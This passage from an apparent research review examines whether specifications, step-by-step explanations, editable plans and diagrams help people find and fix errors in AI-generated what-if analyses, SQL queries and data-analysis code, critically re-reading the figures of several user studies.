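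Even with this help, only 637 specifications, or 52.42 per cent, matched the key. Of the 578 that did not, 58 failed to compile and 520 would have produced a working page with the wrong analysis. The figure of 58 may be too low, because the first version's table of individual mistakes lists 83 cases in which a model misunderstood the format for targets and values, which the researchers class among the errors that stop a specification from running. The same table includes 13 specifications that the coders considered correct even though their readings differed from the key. With either adjustment, most faulty specifications still run.

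The same pattern appears in optimisation modelling, where a language model turns a planning problem into equations and code for a solver. According to *Falsification-Based Verification of LLM-Generated Optimization Models* (2026), silent failures there are more common than syntax errors. The usual test can miss them because a program may return the expected number by accident while enforcing the wrong constraints. *VeriSimpl* (2026) notes that wrong constraints and objectives are hard to detect, especially for non-experts.

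So writing a specification does not turn silent errors into visible failures. Someone has to read it, and some errors would be much easier to see than others. Gathani and colleagues give these examples:

| The question asks for | The specification has | The page shows |
|---|---|---|
| A score increased by 0.5 | The score set to 0.5 | Predictions for the wrong score |
| Effects on both views and sales | Sales as the only outcome | Half the answer |
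| Fewer than 15,000 affiliate impressions a week | No constraint | Plans that may exceed the limit |
| Transactional emails | No scope | Opening rates for all emails |
| The most predictive variables | `top: -5` | The five least predictive |

A careful reader could catch "set to 0.5" by comparing it with the question. The entry `top: -5` is just as visible, but a reader would recognize the error only if they knew that the minus sign reverses the ranking. The constraint, scope and second outcome are missing, so there is no incorrect line for a reader to notice.

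An analyst cannot tell whether some entries are correct without a key to the data. For example, the email dataset stores types of email as numbers, so a scope may select type 1 or type 2 instead of "transactional" or "promotional".

Gathani and colleagues treat the limit of 15,000 affiliate impressions as a constraint in the table but as a scope in the direct-generation experiment. A scope would restrict the analysis to past weeks with fewer than 15,000 impressions, while a constraint would keep every week in the data and limit what a plan may recommend, so the two analyses can give different answers. If the researchers themselves can put the phrase in either field, an analyst may see the right number in the specification and still approve the wrong analysis.

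### Repair when someone names the mistake

The coders sorted the errors into nine categories, four for specifications that could not run and five for those that ran but gave a wrong analysis. To test repair, the researchers told the model that had written each of the 578 faulty specifications what kind of mistake it had made. They also gave it an instruction for fixing that kind of mistake and two or three examples showing faulty and corrected versions side by side.

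Gathani and colleagues report that one round of repair raised the share of correct specifications from 52.42 to 80.42 per cent, leaving 238 still wrong. By these figures, the repair fixed 59 per cent of the faulty specifications.

The paper's breakdown by dataset does not match this total. It lists 79 and 82 faulty specifications after repair for two datasets and at least 57 for each of the other three, which adds up to at least 332. By that count, at most 73 per cent of specifications would be correct. Repair helped on either count, but how much is uncertain.

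Most cases of some mistakes disappeared after the errors were reported to the model. The number of specifications missing a reference to the scope fell from 29 to 4, and the number missing a filter fell from 34 to 2. Models also confused "increase by" with "set to", which turned a 15 per cent rise into a budget of 15 in the profit example. After repair, cases of this mistake fell from five to none for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 combined, but rose from 13 to 15 for GPT-5.

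Repair also created errors. In one case, the specification was meant to raise the number of products from 1 to 30 for customers who had one, and to keep all other customers in the analysis. The model used a scope instead of a filter, which removed the other customers from the results. In other cases, models moved a list of inputs into the constraints, or replaced the change to an input with a scope. These errors differed so much from the original ones that the researchers added a tenth category for them. GPT-5 also returned no specification 14 times after repair, up from 5 before, though a user would at least notice that.

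### Finding the mistake without the answer key

The coders could classify the mistakes because they had compared each specification with the key. In ordinary use there is no key, so Gathani and colleagues tested whether models could find the errors without one.

In the simpler test, a model had to decide whether a specification contained any error. The paper reports an accuracy of 64.06 per cent, but by its own counts the models flagged 145 faulty specifications and passed 103 correct ones out of 405, which is 61.2 per cent. Flagging all 405 would have given 53 per cent. The models missed 70 of the 215 faulty specifications and flagged 87 of the 190 correct ones. If they decided what to repair, about a third of the faulty specifications would go unrepaired, and nearly half of the correct ones would be sent for repair, which can damage them. The repair experiment included no correct specifications,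 so the extent of that damage is unknown.

Models did worse when they had to name the category of error. On 420 specifications, their agreement with human annotators was about 0.23 to 0.26, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. They reported errors at 3 to 23 times the human rate.

The proposed method needs a person to identify the kind of mistake. The reported 80 per cent success rate applies when that person has the answer key and is always right. An analyst without the key would have to notice that something was wrong, work out which field was responsible, and describe the problem well enough for the model to fix it. A failure at any of these steps would lower the success rate.

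### Would the same help have repaired the code?

According to the abstract, targeted repair works because errors in a specification belong to named properties, "unlike errors in directly generated code". But Gathani and colleagues report no equivalent test of repairing the code, which would mean telling the models which component of each faulty page was wrong, providing examples of the fix and counting how many pages became correct. Their experiments show that models often write the wrong analysis in code, but not that it is harder to repair there than in a specification.

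The scoring of the generated pages gives some reason to think such repair could work. For each page, the automated judge read the code, compared it with the key, decided which of the six components were wrong and gave a one-line reason. It agreed with the human scorer 90 per cent of the time. So with the key available, a model could trace many errors in code to a scope, a constraint or an outcome variable, much as the coders did for specifications. The likely advantage of the specification is that a person who cannot read code might be able to do the same, but neither experiment tested this.

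The two success rates are not directly comparable. The direct-generation experiment used 150 questions and an automated judge, while the specification experiment used all 405 questions and human coders. One tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and the other Claude Sonnet 4. Models writing specifications also received worked examples and a corrected question type. Gathani and colleagues say they never compare the two evaluations.

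If the model with the fewest crashes also had the fewest mismatches, and the model with the most crashes had the most mismatches, then the best model generating code directly produced 80 fully correct pages out of 150 (53 per cent) and the worst produced 15 (10 per cent). Specifications averaged 52 per cent before repair. On these rough assumptions, the layer may help weaker models considerably, but it gives no clear first-attempt advantage over the best direct generation.

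Optimisation modelling tests more closely whether a system can repair code one decision at a time. *SAC-Opt* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to extract a list of constraints and an objective from the problem description, then write code for each entry. The model translated each piece of code back into a statement and compared it with the original entry. Where the two differed, it rewrote only that piece. Accuracy improved by an average of 7.7 per cent across seven benchmarks.

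Targeted repair of generated code is therefore possible. But Zhang and colleagues' method depends on a list of named decisions, which is itself an intermediate representation. If the model extracts a constraint wrongly at the start, the error will pass every later comparison. *ORSMT* (2026) also relies on a separate statement of the problem. It translates the written equations and the solver code into a common form, then looks for a specific case where they disagree. Both systems suggest that the benefit comes from having an independent statement to compare the code with, whether or not a compiler produces that code.

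Gathani and colleagues argue that letting a coding agent run its program, read the error messages and try again would mostly remove crashes. A page that answers the wrong question raises no error, so the agent has no signal that anything needs fixing.

*SemOPT* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence for this reply, again from optimisation. A model reviewed and revised its own solver code three times. This corrected 66.7 per cent of the errors that stopped the code or left the solver without a feasible solution, but only 21.4 per cent of those that gave a plausible answer to the wrong problem. Self-review raised overall accuracy from 47.6 to 54.8 per cent on one set of industrial problems, but accuracy fell from 41.4 to 39.6 per cent on a set of complex linear problems.

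Zhou and colleagues also tested a remedy that used a second model instead of people. They trained it to judge whether code matched the problem description, and used its scores to guide a search for better solutions. Accuracy on the industrial problems rose to 64.3 per cent. Their main experiments used GPT-4.1 Nano, a small model, so the results are weak evidence of how well stronger coding agents would catch their own misreadings.

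The what-if results also come from older models. GPT-4o dates from 2024, and GPT-5 and the two Claude models date from 2025. Models have since become much better at writing code, so the crash rates of 17 to 45 per cent are probably out of date. Rates of misreading may have fallen less, because better coding ability does not resolve which of two reasonable meanings a user intended.

No independent group appears to have repeated the experiments. A University of Maryland dissertation, *Empowering Business Professionals with Interactive What-if Analysis*, describes the same benchmark and the same human-guided repair, so it adds no separate evidence. In the error model's notation, the study found that *e′*, the share of faulty specifications, was about 48 per cent for these models. It gives no value for *d′*, the chance that a person notices the fault, because no end users took part. Gathani and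 colleagues propose comparing people who have a specification with people who use a conversational system.

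## Do explanations and diagrams help people find and fix wrong database queries?

Nobody has tested end users on what-if specifications, but several groups have tested people on database queries that a model wrote. The queries are in SQL, a declarative language. If a declarative notation were enough for checking, people who know SQL should catch the model's mistakes by reading the query, and explanations or diagrams should add little.

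### A query with a missing year

Suppose a shop keeps its customers in one table and their orders in another. Someone asks, "How much did German customers spend in 2025?", and the model writes this:

```sql
SELECT SUM(orders.amount)
FROM orders JOIN customers ON orders.customer_id = customers.id
WHERE customers.country = 'Germany'
```

The second line is a join, which puts each order next to the record of the customer who placed it. The third line is a filter that keeps only German customers, and the first line adds up the amounts. After the join, the (invented) data look like this:

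| Customer | Country | Year | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | Germany | 2024 | 300 |
| Anna | Germany | 2025 | 200 |
| Jonas | Germany | 2025 | 100 |
| Claire | France | 2025 | 400 |

The query returns 600 because it includes Anna's order from 2024. Adding the condition `AND orders.year = 2025` would give the right answer, 300. A wrong join can be harder to spot. If the second line matched `orders.id` with `customers.id`, the database would pair order number 1 with customer number 1, regardless of who placed the order, and would still return a believable total.

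Both kinds of error are common. In *Insights into Natural Language Database Query Errors*, Ning, Tian and colleagues (2023) classified the mistakes of four systems on Spider, a benchmark of questions about databases on many subjects. In the most accurate system, which used GPT-4, 42 per cent of the wrong queries had an error in the filter, 31 per cent in the choice of what to return, and 20 per cent in a join. Some had more than one. When asked how many games all the students had played, for example, the system counted the rows in one table instead of adding up the `gamesplayed` column in another. Of this system's wrong queries, 19 per cent were a single word away from the correct version.

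### Three ways to help the reader

DIY, short for Debug-It-Yourself, splits a query into smaller queries and describes each in plain language, much like the numbered steps that Liu and colleagues produced for spreadsheets. For the shop, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Match each order with the customer who placed it.
2. Keep the rows where the country is Germany.
3. Return the total of the amounts.

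DIY also shows what each step returns on a small sample of the data, so a reader might notice an order from 2024 among the results of step 2. Drop-down menus link words in the question to parts of the query. The reader could use them to change Germany to France, but not to add a missing condition.

SQLVis (also spelled SQLViz) draws the query as a graph of its tables, the columns it selects and the keys that connect them. In simplified form, the shop's query would look like this:

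```
[customers] id ------------ customer_id [orders]
country = 'Germany'                     SUM(amount)
```

A diagram would show a wrong join as a line between the wrong columns, but the reader would notice the missing year only by remembering that the question mentioned one.

MISP asks the user about the parts of the query where the model is least certain, such as whether to use a particular column. The answer constrains the model's next attempt. If the model leaves out the year with no sign of uncertainty, the omission doesn't trigger a question.

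### A test in which every query was wrong

Ning and colleagues compared all three aids with plain editing, in which participants saw the query and its result and changed the SQL by hand. The 26 participants came from one American university. Nine had little or no experience of SQL, ten had intermediate knowledge and seven were experienced. Each participant had 45 minutes to repair queries that three pre-GPT-4 models had got wrong, and finished 22 on average. Software randomly assigned each query to one of the aids or to plain editing.

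| Condition | Repaired correctly | Average time | Ranked most useful | Ranked least useful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain editing | 55% | 110 s | 7 people | 6 people |
| DIY | 56% | 111 s | 13 people | 0 people |
| SQLVis | 60% | 116 s | 5 people | 4 people |
| MISP | 53% | 129 s | 1 person | 16 people |

The differences in accuracy (p = 0.82) and overall time (p = 0.52) were not statistically significant. On easy queries, the aids slowed people down. Plain editing took 32 seconds on average, compared with 56 with DIY, 79 with SQLVis and 96 with MISP (p = 0.04).

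Participants clearly preferred DIY even though it did not measurably improve their repairs. Most rated it effective for finding the wrong part of a query, but half said it was not useful for fixing the query. DIY's menus could only replace one item with another, so participants still had to add, delete or rearrange clauses by hand. DIY also did little to help them check their changes. MISP often introduced new errors. When one participant asked it to change a column in the first line of a query, it also changed a column in the join.

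These opinions suggest that DIY helps more with detecting errors than with correcting them, but Ning and colleagues scored only the finished repair and did not count the errors that people located with each aid. They also had little chance of observing missed errors, because if a participant mistook a wrong query for a correct one and moved on without editing it, they treated the query as skipped and removed it. Such cases made up less than 10 per cent of the data, but they may include the failures that an explanation is supposed to prevent. The study also could not test whether any aid led people to edit correct queries, because every query was wrong.

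Ning and colleagues also counted a task as plain editing when the participant ignored the aid, which probably favoured plain editing. Experienced users ignored DIY in almost half of the tasks that offered it, and one explained that most errors were visible at first glance. Novices ignored it in only 14 per cent. The plain-editing results therefore included extra tasks from the people who least needed help, which could hide a real benefit of the aids.

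The study was also too small to rule out a benefit on hard queries. Participants repaired 21 per cent of these by plain editing, 36 per cent with each of DIY and SQLVis, and 29 per cent with MISP. Every figure in this breakdown is a multiple of one fourteenth, which suggests that each is based on 14 tasks. If so, the gap between 21 and 36 per cent is two queries.

Ning and colleagues conclude that people do better with self-contained errors, such as a wrong value in a filter, than with errors that involve several parts of the query. The evidence for this is mixed. The paper reports two sets of success rates by type of error. People repaired fewer than half of the join errors in both sets (40 and 48 per cent), but the rate for errors in how a query groups rows was 30 per cent in one set and 55 per cent in the other.

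Diagrams may still make queries quicker to read. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* (Ipeirotis and Zheng, 2025) cites an earlier experiment in which people interpreted diagrams from a different tool, QueryVis, about 20 per cent faster than SQL text. There was weaker evidence that they also made fewer mistakes.

### Explanations that people can edit

Several of the same researchers then built STEPS, a tool that lets people repair a query by correcting its explanation (Tian, Zhang and colleagues, 2023, *Interactive Text-to-SQL Generation via Editable Step-by-Step Explanations*). STEPS splits a query into its clauses, puts them in the order the database runs them, and translates each into English by fixed rules. The user can rewrite, delete or add a step. To fix the shop's query, they would only need to add "Keep the orders from 2025" after step 2.

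The software then turns the edited steps back into SQL. If the user has only swapped one column, table or value for another, the software makes the same change directly in the query. For anything more complicated, a small language model writes a new clause from the user's sentence. The software then combines the clauses using fixed rules, adding a join if the new clause needs a table that isn't already in the query. Translating back into SQL is less reliable than translating SQL into English, which follows the query exactly. In tests, the model produced the expected clause 90.6 per cent of the time.

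*SQLucid* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2024) adds two links between the explanation and the data. Pointing at a column name in the explanation jumps to that column and highlights it. Clicking on a step shows everything the query has produced up to that point. SQLucid runs these steps on the whole database, while DIY uses a small sample, which can confuse people when the relevant rows are missing from it.

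The designers tested both tools against DIY and MISP. The STEPS study had 24 participants, of whom ten had never used SQL and four could write it fluently. The SQLucid study had 30, of whom 15 had never used SQL and five could write it fluently. In both studies, participants had ten minutes with each tool to work through eight tasks. They asked for the data in their own words, looked at what the model produced, and corrected it if they thought it was wrong.

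| Study | Tool | Tasks finished, of 8 | Tasks correct, of 8 | Accuracy on finished tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STEPS | STEPS | 6.7 | 5.7 | 86% |
| STEPS | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 68% |
| STEPS | MISP | 3.0 | 1.7 | 57% |
| SQLucid | SQLucid | 6.6 | 5.6 | 85% |
| SQLucid | DIY | 5.4 | 3.5 | 67% |
| SQLucid | MISP | 3.0 | 1.6 | 56% |

Each completed task took about a minute and a half with either of the new tools, almost two minutes with DIY, and more than three with MISP. With SQLucid, people who had never used SQL got 5.4 tasks right, nearly as many as the 5.9 that fluent SQL users got right.

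The two papers report almost identical results, but their participants may overlap. The papers share most of their authors, and both quote a participant labelled P12 who makes nearly the same remark about learning SQL from the tool. It is therefore safer to treat the studies as one body of evidence than as independent replications.

Neither study included people who saw only the query or the result, but we can roughly compare SQLucid's results with not checking at all. The model's first query was right in 48 per cent of the SQLucid tasks, so someone who accepted every first query unread would have got about 3.8 of the eight tasks right. Participants using DIY or MISP got fewer right than that in the time allowed. Those using SQLucid got 5.6 right, about 1.8 more than they would have got without checking.

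The same figures suggest that SQLucid users noticed and fixed roughly 70 per cent of the wrong queries, compared with about 37 per cent for DIY and 10 per cent for MISP. These estimates assume that people never made a correct query wrong and that the tasks they finished were a fair sample. The first assumption seems reasonable for SQLucid, since Tian and colleagues' breakdown for it has no category for correct queries that people wrongly changed.

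In a further test of SQLucid, eight people finished 4.9 tasks with an accuracy of 81.6 per cent when they could edit the text but had no links to the data. With both links switched on, they finished 6.4 tasks with an accuracy of 84.3 per cent. The links therefore made people faster but barely more accurate. DIY also has step-by-step explanations, so being able to edit the steps is the most likely reason people did so much better with STEPS and SQLucid.

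### Simulated users and real ones

Tian and colleagues simulated a STEPS user with a program that compared each explanation with the answer key and replaced every wrong step with a correct one. This raised accuracy from 57.6 per cent for the model alone to 97.9 per cent, the highest figure reported for STEPS. Similar simulations gave about 64 per cent for MISP and 65 per cent for DIY. People using STEPS were right on 86 per cent of the tasks they finished, or 71 per cent of all eight tasks.

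Part of this gap comes from people missing errors or running out of time. Another part may come from how they write. The simulated user's corrections came from the translation rules that STEPS uses for its explanations, and an automatic paraphrasing tool then reworded them. The developers had used the same rules and tool to make the training sentences for the clause-writing model. The simulated user therefore wrote in the style of the model's training data, which real people have no reason to do.

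Even people who know the tool well can make mistakes with it. SQLucid's first author used it to complete 100 tasks, taking 1.9 minutes each on average, and got 89 per cent right. Some of the failures came from misunderstanding the data. For a question about French citizens, the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database stored it as "France". An explanation could describe that query accurately and match the question word for word, and the reader would still have to look at the data to find the mistake.

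### Why did editable explanations do better?

Ning and colleagues compared the aids with editing the SQL directly, but both later studies compared the new tool only with other aids. In the STEPS study, participants could see the SQL but not change it. The later studies are good evidence that people who cannot write SQL do better with editable explanations than with menus or yes-or-no questions, but they do not show that a programmer would do better with an editable explanation than with the query itself.

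The tasks differed too. Ning and colleagues used only queries that were wrong to begin with, whereas about half of the first queries in the SQLucid study were right. The later studies also included questions from Spider's "extra hard" category, which the earlier one left out. DIY's accuracy was 56 per cent in the first study and 67 per cent in the SQLucid study, but the second figure includes queries that were right from the start. By a rough estimate, people using DIY in the SQLucid study repaired only 37 per cent of the wrong queries. The drop from 56 per cent makes sense if many of the successful repairs in the first study came from editing the SQL by hand.

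Ning and colleagues tested tools that other groups had designed, while the designers of STEPS and SQLucid tested their own. Designers know which tasks suit their tool and how best to teach it. Participants watched a six-minute tutorial for STEPS, a three-minute one for MISP and a two-minute one for DIY. The designers say the STEPS tutorial was longer because STEPS has more features. To make the comparison fair, they gave all the tools the same visual style, and in the SQLucid study the tools also used the same underlying model. The advantage over DIY is too large for a few extra minutes of training to be the obvious explanation, but a test by an independent group would be more convincing.

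### Studies with newer models

Three studies from 2025 and 2026 used stronger models, although none of them compared an explanation or diagram with the SQL alone.

Ipeirotis and Zheng recruited 20 people who knew SQL and gave them 12 questions about three databases. Half wrote the queries by hand, and half used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote queries they could edit. The people using the tool took 31 per cent less time per question but got 46 per cent right, compared with 64 per cent for those who wrote queries by hand. With so few people, the difference in accuracy could be due to chance (p = 0.08), and part of it came from one session in which the tool kept timing out.

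More than half of the wrong answers in each group were silent errors, in which the query ran normally and returned a plausible result. When asked how many authors were named Adam, four of the ten people with GPT-4o submitted a query that searched for "Adam" anywhere in the name, so it also counted authors such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. They submitted it even though it was a declarative query, shown on the screen, in a language they knew.

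Participants who expressed satisfaction were often wrong. Ipeirotis and Zheng had usable think-aloud recordings from four people in the GPT-4o group. These four made positive remarks during 23 tasks and gave wrong final answers in 10 of them.

A second study, *PleaSQLarify* (Chan, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2026), addressed requests with more than one reasonable meaning. A model wrote many possible queries for the same request, which were then grouped by the results they returned. The tool asks a yes-or-no question about the feature that best separates the remaining groups. Unlike MISP, which asks about words the model is uncertain about, it asks about differences that would change the answer. For "Show all the action movies and romantic comedies lasting 2 hours", one such difference is whether the time limit also applies to the action movies.

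Chan and colleagues tested the tool on 12 people who knew some SQL, with no comparison group. Four said they had not noticed that a request was ambiguous until they saw the alternatives, and five found a reading they thought more useful than their own. But seven of the 12 failed at least once to find a query that matched what they had originally meant. The overall completion rate of 84.4 per cent includes partial solutions and tasks in which people only had to describe groups of queries or explain how they differed, so it does not measure how often people found correct queries. Each database table had fewer than ten rows, so people could check results by eye, which would be impossible with a company's records.

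The most recent study used GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. In *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, Sullivan, Cao and colleagues (2026) gave 16 people wrong queries that even database experts would find difficult, with up to 20 minutes for each. Participants could use ChatGPT as they liked on three of the four tasks, but had only a search engine on the fourth. They correctly repaired 23 of 43 queries with ChatGPT and one of 16 without it. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because the numbers of attempts are so uneven.

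Participants asked ChatGPT for help understanding the query or the task in about 41 per cent of their messages, and asked it to find or fix the error in only 26 per cent. They spent a median of 5.5 minutes working out what the query did and what the task required, compared with a median of 1.3 minutes fixing the query and 1.3 minutes checking the repair. A clearer representation could therefore save time mainly before the repair begins. Even with ChatGPT's help, participants answered only 14 of 24 questions about their understanding correctly.

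GPT-5.4 working alone repaired 90 to 100 per cent of the same queries, far more than people did with its help. One reason is that people often gave it too little information. Of the 60 messages that involved SQL, 33 included neither the task description nor the database structure. Some participants deliberately withheld information because they wanted to solve the problem themselves or could not verify a finished solution.

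The model's high score also depended on the researchers having written each task to have one correct answer. A current model that checked the query against the shop's question would probably detect that the query omits the year, but it could not determine whether "spend" should include orders that customers later returned.

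## Can analysts and business users check an AI's data analysis through steps, plans and diagrams?

A database query is usually a single statement that a reader can check from start to finish. The code for a data analysis tends to be longer. It loads a file, cleans it, drops some rows, combines tables, calculates something and draws a chart, and a mistake at any stage affects everything after it. Tools for checking such code mostly present the stages as written steps, a plan or a diagram, often next to the data. These layers describe a procedure, so they are less declarative than the what-if specifications of Gathani and colleagues, but unlike those specifications, they have been tested with people.

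### What analysts look at when they check

In *How Do Analysts Understand and Verify AI-Assisted Data Analyses?*, Gu, Shang and colleagues (2024) watched 22 employees of a large software company check AI-generated analyses. The group included software engineers, programme managers and a finance manager. Thirteen of them knew at most the basics of programming.

Gu and colleagues gave questions written by data scientists to Code Interpreter, an OpenAI tool that writes and runs Python, and chose ten of its answers, eight of which contained real mistakes. Each participant checked one to four answers. They saw the tool's explanation in plain English, its code with comments, the original data, a table for each intermediate stage, and charts summarising each table. They could sort and filter the tables but could not ask the AI further questions.

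One task was to count the different products that customers bought in November and later returned. The AI instead added up the units returned, so three returned copies of one product counted three times. Another task was to find the five top-rated Nivea products, and the AI missed everything sold under the brand name "Nivea Men".

The 22 people carried out 52 checks. In 41 of these, they began with the procedure, reading the explanation or the code to find out what the AI had done. On 31 occasions, someone noticed a possible problem and kept checking, and on 17 of those they focused next on the data. One analyst realised from the AI's steps that it had not considered Nivea Men, then filtered the original table to look at particular products. People also used the tables to understand the steps, so the procedure and the data were hard to separate in practice. For instance, someone reading about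 a merge would open the merged table to see whether the rows had joined up.

General knowledge helped too. One analyst noticed *Jurassic World* in a list of Bollywood films, and another thought 2,800 flights a day sounded like too many. Several people who didn't know Python translated the code into operations they recognised from SQL or spreadsheet macros, but some of them remained unsure of their conclusions because they could follow only part of the code.

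Reading the procedure could also mislead analysts. One analyst checked the November returns by looking through the original data, then used the AI's explanation and code to work out what the answer should look like. The result matched, so the analyst approved it. The comparison could not reveal the mistake, because the expected answer and the AI's answer both came from the same misreading of the question. A person who reads an intermediate representation before deciding what they want could be misled in the same way.

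Gu and colleagues studied how people check analyses, not how well they do it, but their records give a rough idea of how many problems went unnoticed. Of the 52 checks, 13 were of correct analyses and 39 of faulty ones. In 18 checks, the researchers recorded no moment when the analyst noticed an issue. At most 11 of those were checks of correct analyses, because two people suspected a problem in a correct analysis of actors and directors on Netflix. So in at least seven checks of faulty analyses, the analyst apparently noticed nothing wrong. Everyone had the same display, so the study doesn't show whether the explanation, the code or the tables helped most.

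A reader may need the data as well as the intermediate representation to spot an error, as in the Nivea task and SQLucid's query for "French" citizens. A specification such as `brand: Nivea` would look right to anyone who did not know that the dataset lists Nivea Men as a separate brand.

### Business users who see no code

The analysts at the software company could open the code, but that would be little use to the people studied in *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (Virk and Liu, 2025). Virk and Liu surveyed ten professionals in marketing, sales or business development who had degrees and regularly used marketing data, but had no professional experience of programming or data science.

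Each participant judged eight analyses of 27 weeks of sales and marketing data from an invented television company. A language model, Llama 3.1 70B, had written and run the code, then described its methods and results in plain English. Virk and Liu removed coding errors, leaving only flaws in the approach. They also reviewed every description and corrected any that did not state fully and accurately what the code did, so an inaccurate description could not be the reason a reader missed a flaw.

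Virk and Liu also encouraged participants to check the AI's work carefully. Each task included a highlighted warning that the AI often made mistakes, some of them hard to notice. Participants had to restate the AI's method in their own words before criticising it. The three who did best received a $6 bonus on top of $8 base pay.

Even so, participants did not catch any flaw consistently, and everyone missed some that could have led to a bad business decision. In one task, the AI looked for the combination of prices, advertising and other factors that would maximise sales, but considered only values within the range the company had already tried. Nobody objected that this ruled out the obvious option of spending more on advertising than ever before. In another task, the AI explained sudden peaks in sales without considering holidays or the time of year, and most of these marketing professionals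 did not mention the omission.

Lack of technical knowledge does not fully explain the results, because nearly three quarters of the flaws that people found involved technical content. People were better at objecting to what the description stated, such as faulty logic, than at noticing what it left out. When the task was to add variables that might help predict sales, nobody named the ones the AI should have added. Some people commented on the method only in general terms. A marketing associate, for example, approved of "pitting two models against each other" without questioning how the AI had compared them. Others raised wrong objections, such as that the AI should have used more data for testing its model than for training it.

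Virk and Liu suspected two causes. Readers might overlook AI decisions buried in paragraphs, and they might accept a decision because they couldn't think of an alternative. In a second survey, 18 people with similar backgrounds saw new analyses for the same tasks, this time divided into numbered steps with headings. For half of the tasks, each step also listed two alternatives, with their advantages and drawbacks. A step that compared two predictive models, for example, listed two others the AI could have used.

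The clearest effect came from a question about the best price between $800 and $1,200, for which the AI had tested only $1,000. Eight of nine people noticed this when shown clear steps, compared with five of ten in the first survey and four of nine shown both steps and alternatives. These groups are so small that chance could easily explain the differences. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small samples, gives a p-value of about 0.14 for eight of nine against five of ten. Virk and Liu describe the flaw as relatively obvious, and it is the only one for which they report that the new format alone made a substantial difference.

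The alternatives had mixed effects. On three tasks, people found more flaws with the steps alone, perhaps because the alternatives were technical and distracted them from simpler problems. On four others, they found the most flaws when they saw alternatives, although these flaws were mostly unrelated to those alternatives. Virk and Liu suggest that seeing other options may have prompted people to think harder in general, but they treat this as early evidence.

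Neither survey included a group that saw the code or a group that saw only the results. For people who cannot program, the results-only group would be the more useful comparison, since they would otherwise rely on the results alone. Every analysis in the surveys had a flaw, so the surveys could not show whether readers who complained more were more perceptive or just more suspicious. They do show that an accurate, readable account of an analysis is not enough for business users to check it reliably, even when they are looking for mistakes and have a financial incentive to find them.

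A form with named fields might expose some of these flaws, such as the restriction to past levels of advertising, but nobody has yet compared such a form with these written accounts.

### Assumptions and plans that people can edit

Readers may engage more closely with a layer they can change than with one they can only approve. *Improving Steering and Verification in AI-Assisted Data Analysis with Interactive Task Decomposition* (Kazemitabaar, Grossman and colleagues, 2024) describes two systems built on this idea. The researchers first watched 15 people analyse data with ChatGPT. The participants often had to work out the AI's assumptions from its code, and they used 36 of their 301 messages to correct an assumption.

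The Phasewise system sets out the whole analysis before it writes any code. It lists the columns it selects as relevant, with its assumptions about each one, and the user can edit, add or remove them. It then writes a plan in plain English, which the user can also edit, and finally the code. The Stepwise system works through one small goal at a time. For each step, it lists its assumptions and proposed action, waits for the user to approve or change them, and then writes and runs the code.

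The comparison system worked like ChatGPT. It also listed its assumptions, but users couldn't edit them, and it went straight on to write and run code for the whole task. Users had to send another message to change anything.

All 18 participants were proficient in Python and experienced in data analysis. They did two tasks with each system and had 15 minutes per task. The researchers had altered the data so that the AI always failed without help, and each task contained two problems to resolve. In one task, for example, the AI had to find the most popular Korean dramas with only one genre, but it counted "Unknown" as a genre and did not exclude extreme vote counts.

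Participants told the researcher when they thought they had finished, and the researcher pointed out any remaining problems. The number of these hints therefore measures the errors participants missed.

| | Chat | Phasewise | Stepwise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks attempted | 36 | 36 | 36 |
| Tasks not completed | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Hints about remaining problems | 13 | 10 | 8 |
| Average time on completed tasks | 9 min | 11 min | 10 min |

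In 31 of the 108 attempts, experienced programmers said they had finished while a problem remained. They needed fewer hints with the editable systems, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.61). The times did not differ significantly either, and too few tasks were uncompleted to compare.

Participants' opinions differed much more clearly. They felt significantly more in control with both new systems than with chat, and found it easier to check the AI's work and to step in when it was going wrong. But they did not feel more successful, and they felt more overwhelmed by the amount of information in Phasewise than in chat.

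Some of this feeling of control may have come from features other than the assumptions and plans. Unlike the chat system, both new systems also let people edit the code directly, ask about a selected line, and run a separate query on the data without disturbing the main analysis. Participants ran 82 of these separate queries, about three quarters of them to understand the data, which fits what Gu and colleagues saw among analysts with different skills. Several participants complained that they could not edit the code in the chat system.

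The assumptions changed how some participants approached the task. One said that being able to edit them encouraged criticism, while the chat system's fixed list was easier to accept without question. Another immediately spotted the "Unknown" genre in Phasewise, which showed a table of the column's common values beside its assumptions about the column. The participant could therefore correct an assumption as soon as the data contradicted it.

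But participants still checked the result mainly by reading code and inspecting tables. One said, "you still have to read all the code". Some found the plans too vague to show how the AI would calculate something, so they generated the code first and judged the code instead. Others approved plans that looked reasonable but still expected errors in the code.

Editing also carried risks. The model sometimes ignored a changed assumption when it wrote the code. Changing an earlier stage made the system regenerate everything after it, which discarded any edits already made to later stages. People who discovered this became reluctant to correct early assumptions.

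### A diagram that grows with the code

WaitGPT draws a diagram of an analysis while a language model is still writing the code. Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) designed it after interviewing eight people who used ChatGPT for data analysis. Seven said they found generated code hard to check and tended to turn to something else while the model was writing it.

The system uses fixed rules to find the data operations in the code, such as filtering, sorting, grouping and merging, and shows each as a box. Arrows connect the boxes, and small pictures of tables move along them, growing or shrinking as rows and columns are added or lost. Clicking a box shows the data at that point. If a merge unexpectedly loses half the rows, the user can see where it happened, change the merge in the box, and rerun the analysis without asking for new code.

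For the main test, 12 postgraduate students judged whether ten pieces of generated code were free of errors. They used WaitGPT for half of the tasks and, for the rest, a version without the diagram, in which comments explained the code line by line. The code was identical in both versions. This is closer to the central question than most studies come, because it compares a layer with readable code and includes both right and wrong outputs. Six people judged each task in each version, so the reported percentages convert into numbers of people:

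| Error in the code | Correct judgements with the diagram, of 6 | Correct judgements with commented code, of 6 |
|---|---|---|
| Sorts numbers as text | 5 | 2 |
| Leaves out a grouping condition | 3 | 3 |
| Leaves out a filter | 4 | 5 |
| Fails to drop duplicates (first dataset) | 3 | 3 |
| Fails to drop duplicates (second dataset) | 4 | 3 |
| Combines values wrongly | 5 | 5 |
| **All six faulty analyses** | **24 of 36** | **21 of 36** |
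| **All four correct analyses** | **24 of 24** | **23 of 24** |

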